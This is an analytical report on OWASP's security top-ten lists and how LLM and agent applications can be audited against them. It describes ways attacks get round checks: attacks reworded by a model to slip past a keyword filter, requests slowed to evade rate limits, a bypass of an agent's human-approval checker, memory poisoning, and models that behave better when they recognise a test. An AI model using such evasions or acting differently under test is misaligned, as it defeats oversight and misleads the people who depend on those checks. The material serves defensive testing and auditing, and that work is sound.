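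Elsewhere, the list's influence will probably come through mappings and test reports. This influence is weaker than a requirement, because a company can switch to another list without breaking any rule. It is also harder to see, since the final audit file may mention only the framework the company must comply with.

NIST's overlay for generative AI is the next test of whether official guidance will rely on the list. In the January outline, the template for each control has space for additional references to help with implementation. NIST could cite the LLM Top 10 there, which would make it an official example for federal agencies but not a requirement.

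## Can an LLM application pass or fail the list?

Companies often receive the LLM list as a test report with a result beside each of the ten entries. A tester can give a plain yes or no for some entries. But for prompt injection, which is first on the list, even a perfect score is an estimate that covers only the kinds of attack the tester tried.

### The fix that models lack

To close the hole in the online shop's search box, a programmer replaces the pasted-together query with a line like this:

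`SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = ?`

The question mark is a placeholder for the customer's text, which the database receives separately and only compares with product names. A customer who types part of a database query gets no results. A reviewer can confirm the fix by reading the line, and it also works against future attacks because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

A language model reads instructions and data in one stream, so a programmer cannot separate them with a placeholder as in a parameterised database query. According to Respan, OWASP says in its 2026 entry on prompt injection that there is no clean equivalent of the parameterised query. Developers can mark outside text as untrusted, choose a model trained to prioritise their instructions, and screen input for suspicious wording. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every such measure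 "lowers probability without reaching zero".

The Center for Internet Security, which publishes the Critical Security Controls, issued a guide for AI systems in April 2026. *CIS Safeguards for AI Tooling* quotes the guide's instruction that developers insert users' text as passive data. An auditor can confirm that the application keeps the text in a separate field, but the model reads that field along with everything else and may still follow instructions in it. The guide also requires ordinary program logic outside the model to decide whether an action is authorised, and this requirement is easier to enforce.

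Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now commonly seen as unavoidable. When the LLM list first appeared, he said, people had only a general sense of how the models worked. Prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, and they believed developers could largely avoid it by taking enough care. That belief proved false.

Before the 2026 edition, OWASP had already written in the 2025 entry that it was "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention", as quoted in PID:one's *OWASP LLM01:2025*. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that the 2025 edition left some hope that a model could resist being fooled, while the new one is based on the assumption that every model will be fooled. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's September announcement, Wilson recommended "putting enforceable controls around what these systems can access,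 decide and do".

If a tester finds SQL injection, somebody has made a mistake that a programmer can correct, but a successful prompt injection may show only that the tester was persistent. A carefully built LLM application can sometimes fail the same test that a careless one sometimes passes.

### What 300 clean attempts establish

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 300 injection attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of all 300 failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of error can therefore rule out success rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. When no attempt succeeds, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

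| Attempts, none successful | Highest success rate still plausible (95% bound) | Successes that rate would allow in 10,000 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A vulnerable application can pass a security test by luck. If one attack in 1,000 works, about three out of four tests of 300 attempts will end without a success, yet attackers who make 10,000 attempts a day will succeed about ten times.

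The tester also needs a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. In one of LatticeFlow's tests, an automated attacker holds a long conversation with the application, and a judge then marks the transcript as hijacked or not. If the judge missed half of the hijacks, a success rate of up to 2% would still be plausible after 300 attempts with no detected hijacks.

The bigger problem is that the calculation treats the tester's 300 attempts as a random sample of what attackers will send. Attackers can keep trying new inputs until one works and then repeat it. That input may succeed half the time, and the 1% bound doesn't cover it unless the tester happened to include something similar. The 300 attempts also provide less evidence than 300 independent ones if most are small variations on a few ideas.

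Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, takes the objection further. He told ReversingLabs that people can review and sign off traditional software because its behaviour is fixed, but an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs. He would focus on noticing failures quickly and letting the system adapt. His argument is strong for the model's own behaviour but weaker for what the software around it permits, because an email connection without a send function can't send anything, whatever the model outputs.

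### Which defence covers which entry?

In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tried to separate the effects of different defences by building four small test applications and attacking each with the same 17 prepared inputs and requests. The first application had no defences. The second refused messages that matched any of eight suspicious patterns. The third limited usage, with a cap on answer length, one permitted model and at most five requests a second from one address. The fourth had both sets of defences, required a login to see its tools, and removed personal data and passwords from its replies.

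The table shows the number of findings (observed cases of vulnerable behaviour). One attack could produce several findings because the test program sent it to more than one address. The codes are from the 2025 edition.

| Entry | No defences | Refusal filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (LLM01) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
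| Excessive agency (LLM06) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage (LLM07) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption (LLM10) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The refusal filter appears to stop prompt injection and system prompt leakage. The usage limits appear to stop them too, although they don't depend on what a message means. Maiorano traced this to the speed of the test program, which sent requests so quickly that the application rejected many of them for exceeding the rate limit. In a second experiment, the usage limits had a blocking rate of at least 98% at first, but they blocked nothing once Maiorano slowed the requests to stay under the limit. An attacker who sent requests slowly would have got through, but a buyer reading the first results would have believed the product had a protection it lacked.

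For the second experiment, Maiorano had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword each of 60 attacks five times. The model had to keep the attack's purpose and avoid the telltale words.

| Refusal filter | Original attacks blocked | Reworded attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| System prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

With the filter in place, the six prompt injection attacks in the first experiment produced no findings. On a broader set, the same filter blocked only a fifth of the attacks, and it lost most of that small effect once they were reworded. A company could have reported a clean LLM01 result from the first set, but that result would have reflected the choice of test inputs more than the application.

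The size of the drop is uncertain. Only eight of the original attacks concerned system prompt leakage, and five rewordings of one attack are not independent tests. Maiorano checked 15 of the 300 rewordings by hand to see whether they kept the purpose of the attack.

Maiorano also put a real model behind the filter and saw the same blocking rates, which suggested that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable in that setup. This finding is hard to accept because the test counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained the filter's fixed phrase, so it could have missed refusals the model worded differently.

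The excessive agency result is more dependable. The test program mainly checked whether the application showed its tools to users who had not logged in, and rewording a question can't bypass a login. But this check covers only part of the entry, since an application that requires a login can still give its model too many tools.

### Testing models against the list

Some researchers test the model instead of the application. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) wrote 100 hostile prompts, ten for each entry in the 2025 edition. They asked ten of Meta's Llama models about each prompt, "is this prompt safe or not?" They counted the threat as detected if the answer contained the word "unsafe".

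The best model, a small Meta model trained to classify content, detected 76 of the 100 prompts. Two general models not trained to follow instructions detected none, but an instruction-trained version of one of them detected 54. That version caught all ten prompt injections but none of the ten attempts to extract hidden instructions. With only ten prompts per entry, a model with a true detection rate of 74% could still get a perfect score.

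Shahin and Alsmadi conclude that small, specialised models often beat larger general ones at security, but their design can't support much of that. They describe all 100 prompts as hostile and report no false alarms, so a model that called everything unsafe would have come first. They also limited answers to ten tokens, or a few words, and counted any answer without "unsafe" as a miss. Some models may therefore have scored zero because they didn't answer in the expected form.

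Even a good score would be weak evidence that an application is secure. A company deals with supply chain risk, for example, by checking where its files come from. One model labelled all ten supply chain prompts unsafe, which Shahin and Alsmadi call remarkable resilience, but a company running that model could still have installed a tampered file.

### What can an auditor check?

An auditor can check some of the ten entries more conclusively than others. The table lists them from most to least checkable, but the order is a matter of judgement.

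| Entry | What an auditor can settle | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded Consumption | Whether limits on input size, speed and spending stop a request that exceeds them | Whether the limits are low enough |
| Excessive Agency | Which tools and permissions the model has, and whether risky actions wait for approval | Whether the task needs them all |
| Improper Output Handling | Whether the next program treats the model's output as untrusted | Formats that nobody tried |
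| Supply Chain | Whether each file matches the supplier's signature | Whether the supplier's own file was sound |
| Hidden Context Exposure | Whether the hidden instructions contain passwords or other secrets | Whether users can extract the rest |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Whether the search returns only documents the user may see | Whether an attacker can push a planted document to the top |
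| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Which data the application can reach, and whether they end up in logs | Whether the model reveals data it has read |
| Data and Model Poisoning | Who can change the training data and documents | Whether the model has a hidden backdoor |
| Prompt Injection | Whether filters and permission checks are in place | How often an attack succeeds |
| Misinformation | Whether anyone checks answers before acting on them | Whether the error rate is acceptable for this use |

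Improper output handling is among the easiest risks on OWASP's list to check. A tester can replace the model with a small program that returns dangerous text and watch what the application does with it. If the text goes into a database query, passing it as a parameter prevents SQL injection, just as it does for user input.

A pass on permissions also has limits. In March 2026, the security company PromptArmor found a way around the approval step in an agent from the data company Snowflake, according to *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), an unsigned blog post. The agent was supposed to ask a person before running certain commands, but its checker overlooked one way of writing them. An auditor who had ticked "human approval" would have been right that the control existed, even though it could be bypassed. However, Snowflake could fix the checker, and a tester can now confirm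 that the fix works, whereas nobody can confirm a fix for a model's general tendency to trust its input.

Limits on permissions also cap the damage without removing it. Even if a fooled agent can access only one record, 100 successful attacks a day would expose up to 100 customers when the records belong to other people. Hayes told ReversingLabs that such a breach shrinks to "a log entry", which is true only if the record belongs to the person asking.

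A spending limit is simpler to verify, but the tester has to check the right one. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. An application that limits each user to ten messages a minute could therefore still run up an enormous bill on a single message. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, and limits on the number of steps an agent takes.

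Whether an application's rate of misinformation is acceptable depends on its use. A museum chatbot that gets 2% of questions about opening hours wrong will annoy some visitors, but software that fills in drug doses with the same error rate would be dangerous. OWASP's misinformation entry covers both, so OWASP can't set a single pass mark for it.

The categories a tester can assess also depend on access. According to Respan, someone who can only chat with an application can test some categories, but testing for supply chain and poisoning risks requires information about how the company builds the application and where its data comes from. Even with that information, poisoning is hard to detect, because a backdoor can stay inactive until someone sends the right trigger, and the model passes routine tests in the meantime. Respan advises testers to label untested categories as untested instead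 of counting them as passes. This advice is sound, and Respan gives it even though it sells such tests and the advice makes its own reports look less impressive.

### LLM06 has had three meanings

A test result is useful later only if readers can tell which risk it concerned. OWASP numbers the entries by rank, so the numbers move whenever the ranking does. Respan's comparison of the three editions gives these meanings:

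| Code | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
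| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

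Only LLM01 has kept its meaning throughout. Excessive agency has moved from LLM08 to LLM06 to LLM03, and eight of the ten codes changed meaning in August 2026.

Suppose a hospital's January 2026 contract requires its chatbot supplier to "test for LLM06 every quarter". In January the supplier checked what the chatbot's credentials allowed it to do. In September a new employee downloads the current list, sees that LLM06 is now unbounded consumption, and tests the spending limits instead. The chatbot passes and the supplier has followed the contract as the employee reads it, but nobody has checked the chatbot's permissions since the summer.

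Published documents already have this problem. A catalogue of security controls from the research organisation RAND links some of them to "LLM06: Sensitive Information Disclosure" without saying that this is the 2023 numbering, although it includes the year in codes from OWASP's list of programming interface risks, such as API4:2023. Maiorano's paper names its edition, but a reader who remembers only that LLM06 needed all the defences and looks up the code today would conclude that usage limits can't control unbounded consumption, when Maiorano found that they can.

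People also lose track of when an entry joined the list. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), a reference page, lists excessive agency as a 2025 addition, although it was on the first list as LLM08.

Writing "LLM06:2025" adds five characters and prevents most of the confusion. Many existing documents omit the year, and the only fix for those is to work out which edition their writers meant.

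### The AI verification standard

OWASP has a more testable document for AI systems, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). It follows the model of ASVS, the web standard that OWASP recommends to toolmakers in place of the Web Top 10. Version 1.0, which OWASP lists as the latest stable release, has 191 requirements in twelve chapters on subjects such as training data, access control, agents and monitoring. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle personal data or deal with customers, and level 3 for critical infrastructure and similar uses. OWASP says most systems in production should aim for at least level 2.

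Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3, from the chapter on agents, reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." These credentials are the keys that prove an agent's identity to other software, and replacing them regularly limits how long a stolen key works. A tester can determine whether an application passes or fails by asking for the schedule, comparing it with the dates on the keys and trying an old one.

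OWASP asks people to include the version when they cite a requirement, because the numbers may change in later releases. It does not change a release after publishing it. A contract that cites v1.0-C9.4.3 will therefore keep its meaning, but one that cites the "OWASP LLM Top 10" may change in meaning when a new edition of the list comes out.

But a company can comply with the sample requirement without becoming much safer, because "a defined schedule" could be once every ten years. Stevens and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the payment card standard.

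The requirements on prompt injection raise a harder problem. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* discusses a pre-1.0 draft in which OWASP required applications to screen all outside input with detection rules or a classifier. The draft set no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. Maiorano's refusal filter is a set of detection rules, so a company could have met the requirement with a filter that stopped one in twenty reworded injections. The standard's *Preface* says people can objectively validate whether an application conforms. For this requirement, they could confirm that a filter exists, but a customer also wants to know how well it works.

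The blog's writer also worries about models that recognise a test and behave better during it. OWASP's draft covered this only at the third level, and the writer would move it to the first, arguing that otherwise every result is suspect. That goes too far, because although such a model could make an injection test look better than it should, it can't change a key's expiry date or raise its own spending limit if the software around it enforces both. The concern is another reason to give most weight to checks on limits the software enforces.

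Companies that rent a model from a provider can't inspect the training data or the model itself, and the blogger guesses that they control perhaps 10% of what the standard covers. They need evidence from the provider for the rest. The blogger suggests marking which controls belong to the customer and which to the provider, so that each could show compliance separately. That would help, because a customer's "pass" on training data may otherwise mean only that the provider answered a questionnaire.

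The standard is stronger on agents. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an article by Beard for the assurance company LRQA, lists requirements for execution budgets, human approval of high-impact actions, isolated tools and a way to stop an agent. An auditor can check most of these directly. In September, the GenAI Security Project took over another document on agents, the Agent Control Standard, which deals with enforcing limits while an agent is running.

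Some consultants use the standard before there is anything to test. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) describes sending its questions to development teams at the design stage, such as whether an agent can use privileged tools without enough authorisation. The company says teams then find gaps earlier and redesign less. It gives no figures and sells this kind of work, but the reasoning is plausible because permissions are much easier to restrict before other software depends on them.

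### The testing guide and the scoring system

The AI Testing Guide, which OWASP (2025) released on November 26, 2025, explains how to test an application rather than what the application must achieve. It provides repeatable test cases for four layers of an AI system: the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. For example, test case AITG-APP-01 covers prompt injection. The guide also covers bias, false statements and other failures outside security, arguing that security alone doesn't make a system trustworthy.

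OWASP calls the guide a standard, but following its method doesn't establish how good a result has to be. Shahin and Alsmadi based their prompts on the guide, yet they measured whether models could label an attack. A buyer who reads "tested according to the OWASP guide" should ask what the tester attacked, how many times and with what access. The guide also draws on the 2025 edition of the LLM list, so anyone using the two together should check the entry numbers.

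The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), one of the nine frameworks in the 2026 edition's appendix, rates how severe a flaw is once a tester has found it. A team with one injection that exposes hidden instructions and another that lets an agent delete files can use the ratings to decide which to fix first. Like a CVSS score, the rating doesn't measure a particular organisation's risk. It also doesn't cover attacks the tester didn't try, so an application with no scored flaws may be secure or may have been tested only briefly.

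## What happens to risks that are left off the lists?

Vendors build tests, courses and scorecards around the ten entries of an OWASP list. If a tester checks only for the risks named in the headings, an unlisted flaw can stay in an application for years before anyone looks for it.

OWASP usually widens an existing entry to include a risk that would otherwise be left off. The risk is then nominally on the list, but a busy reader can't tell from a heading such as "Broken Access Control" that the entry covers forged requests.

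### Three web risks that lost their places

| Risk | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site request forgery | 8th | Dropped | Part of Broken Access Control | Part of Broken Access Control |
| Unvalidated redirects | 10th | Dropped | Part of Broken Access Control | Part of Broken Access Control |
| Server-side request forgery | Not listed | Not listed | 10th | Part of Broken Access Control |

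When OWASP (2017) released that year's list, Andrew van der Stock explained why it no longer included cross-site request forgery. He had added the flaw in 2007 without any data, believing that about 100% of applications had it. By 2017 the figure was under 5%, too low for one of the eight places based on test data, and survey respondents had not voted for it either. He called the removal "a sign of success". But the 2007 figure was a guess, so nobody knows how far the flaw declined. Van der Stock also said that modern frameworks protect developers without any effort on their part, so it is unclear how much of the decline is due to the list.

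OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Release Notes* (2017) put the change under the heading "Merged or retired, but not forgotten". Dark Reading's *New OWASP Top 10 List Includes Three New Web Vulns* reported that not everybody agreed with that year's changes.

The flaw has since risen from ninth to fourth place in MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024), and to third in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Its CVE records increased from 1,301 to 1,750, according to MITRE (2025), but the total for all 25 weaknesses grew faster, so its share fell from 6.6% to 6.2%. None of its records in the 2025 list were in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, compared with seven for cross-site scripting and four for SQL injection. On that evidence, OWASP was right to think that other flaws deserved the space more.

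An unvalidated redirect is a link to a trusted site that forwards the visitor wherever the link's author chooses. A criminal can email someone a link that shows their bank's real address but takes them to a copy of its login page. OWASP removed unvalidated redirects from its top ten in 2017, for the same reasons it removed cross-site request forgery, and later filed the weakness under broken access control. The fix is to allow only approved destinations, so a developer who corrects every permission check would still leave the redirect open.

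There is little evidence that testers or developers neglected either risk after 2017. A rise in CVE records could mean that developers took less care or that researchers looked harder. Companies also still had reason to check for cross-site request forgery because the payment card standard continued to list it. The open-source scanner ZAP still tests for it, but the *OWASP_2021_A10* label puts that test under server-side request forgery, a different flaw with a similar name, so anyone who sorts ZAP's results by OWASP category would find it under the wrong heading.

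A scanning company such as Veracode could settle the question from its own records. It would need to measure how many customers tested for the dropped flaws, and how quickly they repaired them, before and after November 2017, then compare the changes with those for flaws that stayed on the list. The comparison would have to stop before 2020, because browsers began blocking many forged requests by default that year.

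Server-side request forgery had its own entry for a much shorter time. Suppose a shop lets sellers add a product picture by typing its web address, and the shop's server fetches the picture. An attacker can type the address of an internal system instead, and the server may fetch that too. Practitioners voted this risk first in the survey for the 2021 edition. In OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), the project leaders already hoped to merge it into a larger category later, and they did so in the next edition.

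The merger nominally moved the risk from tenth place to first, but made it one of 40 weakness types under a heading about permissions. Its average impact score in 2021 was 6.72, while the average for all of broken access control in 2025 is 3.84. A manager who reads only the category's score can't tell that it contains a risk much more damaging than the average.

Cross-site scripting is the clearest example of the drawbacks of merging. In 2017 van der Stock refused to fold it into injection because he thought it would swamp discussion of the other injection flaws, and because the remedies were very different. He promised to defend the decision until cross-site scripting had declined as far as cross-site request forgery. OWASP merged it in 2021, although it was still among the most reported weaknesses.

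Tanya Janca, a lead author of the 2025 OWASP Top Ten, said in Stack Overflow's podcast interview *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026) that cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery and server-side request forgery left the list because publicity had prompted the industry to respond. That is plausible for cross-site request forgery, but cross-site scripting lost its own entry because it was merged into another, and it remains the most reported weakness in MITRE's ranking.

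### The near misses of 2025

OWASP ranked 12 categories from the test data for the 2025 edition, so it had to drop some. Janca told Stack Overflow that one of the original groups was "poor code quality". She objected that it described every flaw and that OWASP could only advise people to write better code. The leaders split it into lack of resilience, where an application can't stay up or recover, and mishandling of exceptional conditions, where it reacts badly to errors.

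After the split, error handling and resilience came out almost level. Janca recalls a difference of about two in a dataset with millions of results. She argued that fixing an application's error handling would also solve most of its resilience problems, but not the reverse, and her colleagues agreed. Brian Glas instead credits the survey with getting error handling onto the list, so the leaders' accounts differ. Keeping one broad category would have put both risks on the list, but under a heading too broad to help anyone.

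OWASP published three runners-up in a separate "next steps" section: resilience, memory management failures, and "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code". Janca admitted that memory errors are not a big problem on the web, but the team included them because many people treat the list as a guide to all software, not just web applications.

The entry on AI-generated code is about developers who accept a model's code without reading and understanding it, a habit known as vibe coding. Janca wanted to warn about it, but her colleagues said there was "literally zero data" for it in their dataset, and the 2017 dispute over an entry with little data behind it had made them nervous. They agreed to publish the advice and say openly that the data did not support it.

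The dataset could hardly have supported it, because contributors report how many applications contain a weakness, not who or what wrote the faulty code. Janca would like companies to share their security incident reports, which might show whether a flaw came from a programmer, an AI assistant or a third-party package. Few companies write such reports, and fewer want to publish them.

Veracode found in 2025 that nearly half of AI-generated code contains security flaws, according to ITPro's *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them*. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that models write worse code than people, whose code is often insecure too. Janca's experience better illustrates why somebody has to read the output. She asked an AI tool to translate 80 training examples into another programming language and ran out of time to check them all. Around the 64th example, in front of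 a client, she discovered that the tool had deleted her error handling and made the program print its internal details on the screen.

These three risks have a page of advice but no place in the ranking, and a contract that requires protection against "the OWASP Top 10" doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover most of MITRE's catalogue, because the ten categories contain only 248 of its 968 weakness types, or 26%. That percentage makes the list look narrower than it is, since the catalogue also covers hardware and many of the excluded types have nothing to do with websites.

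### What disappeared from the LLM list

Four of the entries from 2023 no longer exist under their original names or scope:

| 2023 entry | What became of it in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Insecure Plugin Design | Dropped; what remains of it is under Excessive Agency |
| Model Theft | Merged into Unbounded Consumption |
| Model Denial of Service | Replaced by the broader Unbounded Consumption |
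| Overreliance | Recast as Misinformation |

Model theft only partly fits the entry it was moved into. Copying a model's behaviour by sending it an enormous number of questions uses a lot of computing, but an employee can steal the model's files without doing so, and spending limits won't prevent that. In the 2026 edition, OWASP focused the entry on runaway costs, which moved it further from theft.

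Plugins connect a model to outside software, and a badly designed one might run whatever the model sends it. Sandy Dunn, who worked on the 2025 edition, described the old plugin entry as merged into supply chain, but the supply chain entry is about where models and other components come from. Plugins with too many functions or permissions now come under excessive agency, which OWASP said it widened for 2025 because of the growing use of agents. The subject returned under another name within two years, when voters ranked attacks through MCP, the protocol that connects models to tools, seventh of the 20 candidates for 2026.

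The MCP candidate was one of six that the working group held back in 2026. Lambros and Wilson discuss two others at length, persistent memory poisoning and weaponised LLM abuse, in which the attacker uses a model as a tool. Two more appear in their text only as codes, NEW-ITSCD and NEW-MSDA, and ranked near the bottom in both the vote and the incident records. They say the group is still tracking all six.

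Readers can find advice on some of these risks elsewhere. OWASP published a guide to building secure MCP servers in February 2026, according to *OWASP*, a page on the anonymous reference site ai-era.pages.dev. OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection covers instructions that an attacker writes into a model's memory, which Invicti says affect every later session that reads them. Voters ranked this risk, known as memory poisoning, fourth, but a team that works from the ten headings could easily miss the paragraph about it.

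The working group folded four narrower risks into existing entries:

- *Cross-modal safety bypass*, in which an attack arrives through an image, video or sound, went into prompt injection.
- *Compositional fine-tuning alignment subversion*, in which further training undoes a model's safeguards, went into data and model poisoning.
- A third appears in Lambros and Wilson's text only as ROLL-SICG, near the bottom of both rankings.
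- The last may be misplaced trust in files such as models, since Invicti lists this as part of the supply chain entry.

Mend.io (2026), a company that sells application security tools, calls this "the right editorial call" and argues that OWASP is right to direct attention to everything a model reads, not just the prompt. The merger mostly works for cross-modal attacks, because limits on what the model can do protect the application whether an instruction comes as text or as a picture. But a filter that reads only text won't detect an instruction inside a picture. A company could therefore test its chatbot only with typed attacks, report a result for prompt injection and never test for cross-modal attacks, which used to be a separate candidate.

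### What the LLM list doesn't try to cover

Some risks are missing because OWASP considers them outside the list's subject. The largest group is harms that involve no security flaw, such as a hiring tool that discriminates against some applicants or a recommendation engine that leads people towards extremism. Lambros and Wilson exclude these cases because nobody has exploited a vulnerability in a language model.

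OWASP doesn't apply this boundary consistently. Misinformation is on the list, even though a model can give a wrong answer without any attacker or security flaw. That entry covers an assistant that invents a qualification for a job applicant, but no entry clearly covers one that ranks qualified women below less qualified men, which may harm more people and break the law. A company that treats the LLM list as its complete list of AI risks would need another source to cover discrimination.

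The list also leaves out attackers' own use of AI. A fraudster might clone a finance director's voice and phone an employee to demand a payment. The employer can't fix the fraudster's software, and its best defence is a rule that somebody calls the director back on a known number. That has little to do with building LLM applications, so the omission makes sense. It is harder to justify for a company that runs a public chatbot. If the fraudster uses that chatbot to write the script for the call, the company can detect the abuse or refuse the request, and it may reasonably expect an AI security list to mention this risk.

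The list also leaves out ordinary software bugs, which Shifat and colleagues found to be common in LLM packages. If a chatbot that stores conversations in a database carelessly pastes a model's reply into a query, the mistake is improper output handling on the LLM list, but the same mistake with a customer's name is injection on the web list. A parameterised query fixes both, but a test based only on the LLM list might find the first and miss the second. Almost every LLM application with a web page needs both lists.

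### When a model becomes an actor

OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 9, 2025, according to TrustThink's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* (2025). Its entries, which Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, also lists, are in brief:

| Rank | Entry | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker replaces the agent's goal with another. |
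| 2 | Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. |
| 3 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with passwords or rights it should not have. |
| 4 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or description from outside is malicious. |
| 5 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs code that an attacker controls. |
| 6 | Memory & Context Poisoning | False information stays in what the agent remembers. |
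| 7 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Somebody alters or fakes messages between agents. |
| 8 | Cascading Failures | One agent's mistake spreads through connected systems. |
| 9 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent is persuasive. |
| 10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended behaviour and keeps going. |

OWASP says more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to the list. The project based it on an earlier catalogue, *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations*, in which it reasoned through how agents could go wrong. CyberSaint says each entry refers to this catalogue and to the related LLM entries. OWASP's group on agents had also collected incidents, but the 46 that Lambros and Wilson used would be too few to rank ten risks, so the order must depend mostly on judgement.

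Sources roughly agree on when a team needs the agentic list. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* reports that both lists apply to a model with tools, lasting memory and permission to act. A10 Networks, a network equipment company, bases the distinction on authority, because an attacker can take over the credentials and permissions an agent works with. Mend.io suggests asking whether each component can call tools, whether it remembers anything between sessions, and what it can write to.

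If the email assistant only summarises messages that a program hands to it, the LLM list is enough. If it can send messages, an injected instruction can lead to tool misuse, so the team needs the agentic list as well. The LLM list still applies because the assistant can still leak data or run up costs. When the OWASP GenAI Security Project released the agentic list, Steve Wilson said the LLM list would remain a core resource, but Mend.io writes as if a team should move from one list to the other.

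Some risks can fall between the LLM and agentic lists. Suppose a chatbot stores what each customer tells it but can't use any tools. It isn't an agent by A10 Networks' test, so its developers might never open the agentic list. If an attacker stores a false bank account number in its memory, the chatbot could give that number to the customer weeks later. Memory poisoning is sixth on the agentic list, but the working group kept it off the LLM list. The developers would have to find the passage about memory under prompt injection, and even that might not cover an attacker who stores a false fact instead of an instruction.

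Attacks on systems that contain no language model, such as software that detects card fraud, are another gap. OWASP's draft Top 10 for machine learning would be the natural place for them, but that draft is dormant, according to the reference page *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*.

### More lists, fewer priorities

OWASP also has ranked lists for programming interfaces and for non-human identities, which are the accounts that software uses. Equixly (2025) compares the programming interface list with the web list. A company that builds a shopping agent with a website and a programming interface could reasonably consult four lists with 40 entries in total.

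Each OWASP list gives better advice on its subject than a single combined list could. The web list has no room to explain how messages between agents go wrong, and a programmer working on a login page doesn't need to know. Separate lists also let OWASP's volunteers revise the advice on agents without waiting for another round of web test data.

Nobody ranks the entries of different lists against each other. The web list ranks broken access control first, the LLM list prompt injection, and the agentic list goal hijack. A team that can take on only one project this month has to choose among them without OWASP's help, though a ranked list is supposed to make that choice easier. Dunn thought a list of 20 would be overwhelming, but anyone building an agent now gets 20 entries from the GenAI Security Project alone.

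Some of the 40 entries overlap. Supply chain risks are third on the web list and fourth on both AI lists, and one inventory of outside components would help with all three. A company that assigns each list to a different team might make that inventory three times. The market encourages this division because vendors can sell separate products for generative AI and for agents, and OWASP's expanded directory of security products has a separate view for each, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project.

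The extra lists therefore help specialists, who can ignore the others, more than they help a small company that needs all of them. A short document combining the overlapping entries would help that company more than a fifth list.

### Threat modelling

Security specialists usually recommend threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong in one particular system. A team diagrams the system's parts and the data that passes between them. For each part, it asks how an attacker, a careless user or a breakdown could cause harm, then decides which problems to prevent and how to check that the prevention works. NVISO recommends doing this early, while the design can still change.

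Lists are still useful as prompts in such a session. The *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a threat-modelling map that one person maintains online, includes problems that are easy to overlook, such as people approving an agent's requests without reading them or nobody being able to erase an agent's memory after an attack. It tells users to check first whether an item applies to them and score its likelihood and impact only after studying their own system.

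A threat model contains only the risks its authors think of. Janca described on Stack Overflow's podcast how Elections Canada paid for a code review and a penetration test and fixed every flaw they found. A second code reviewer then found many more. Janca thinks some flaws remained even after a second penetration test, because only four people had looked for them. A small team with no security specialist may do better to start with a published list and add to it.

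Janca also gave an example of why people's threat models differ. A knock on the door in the middle of the night may annoy her interviewer but make her fear for her life. Suppose a charity builds a chatbot for people with violent partners. It passes tests for all ten LLM risks, and nobody can read old conversations without the password. But the partner may know the password or pick up an unlocked phone. No OWASP list ranks this risk, because the software is working as its programmers intended. A team that asked who would want to read the conversations, and what access that person already had, would probably notice the risk within minutes. The charity could then stop storing conversations and add a button that instantly replaces the page with a weather forecast.
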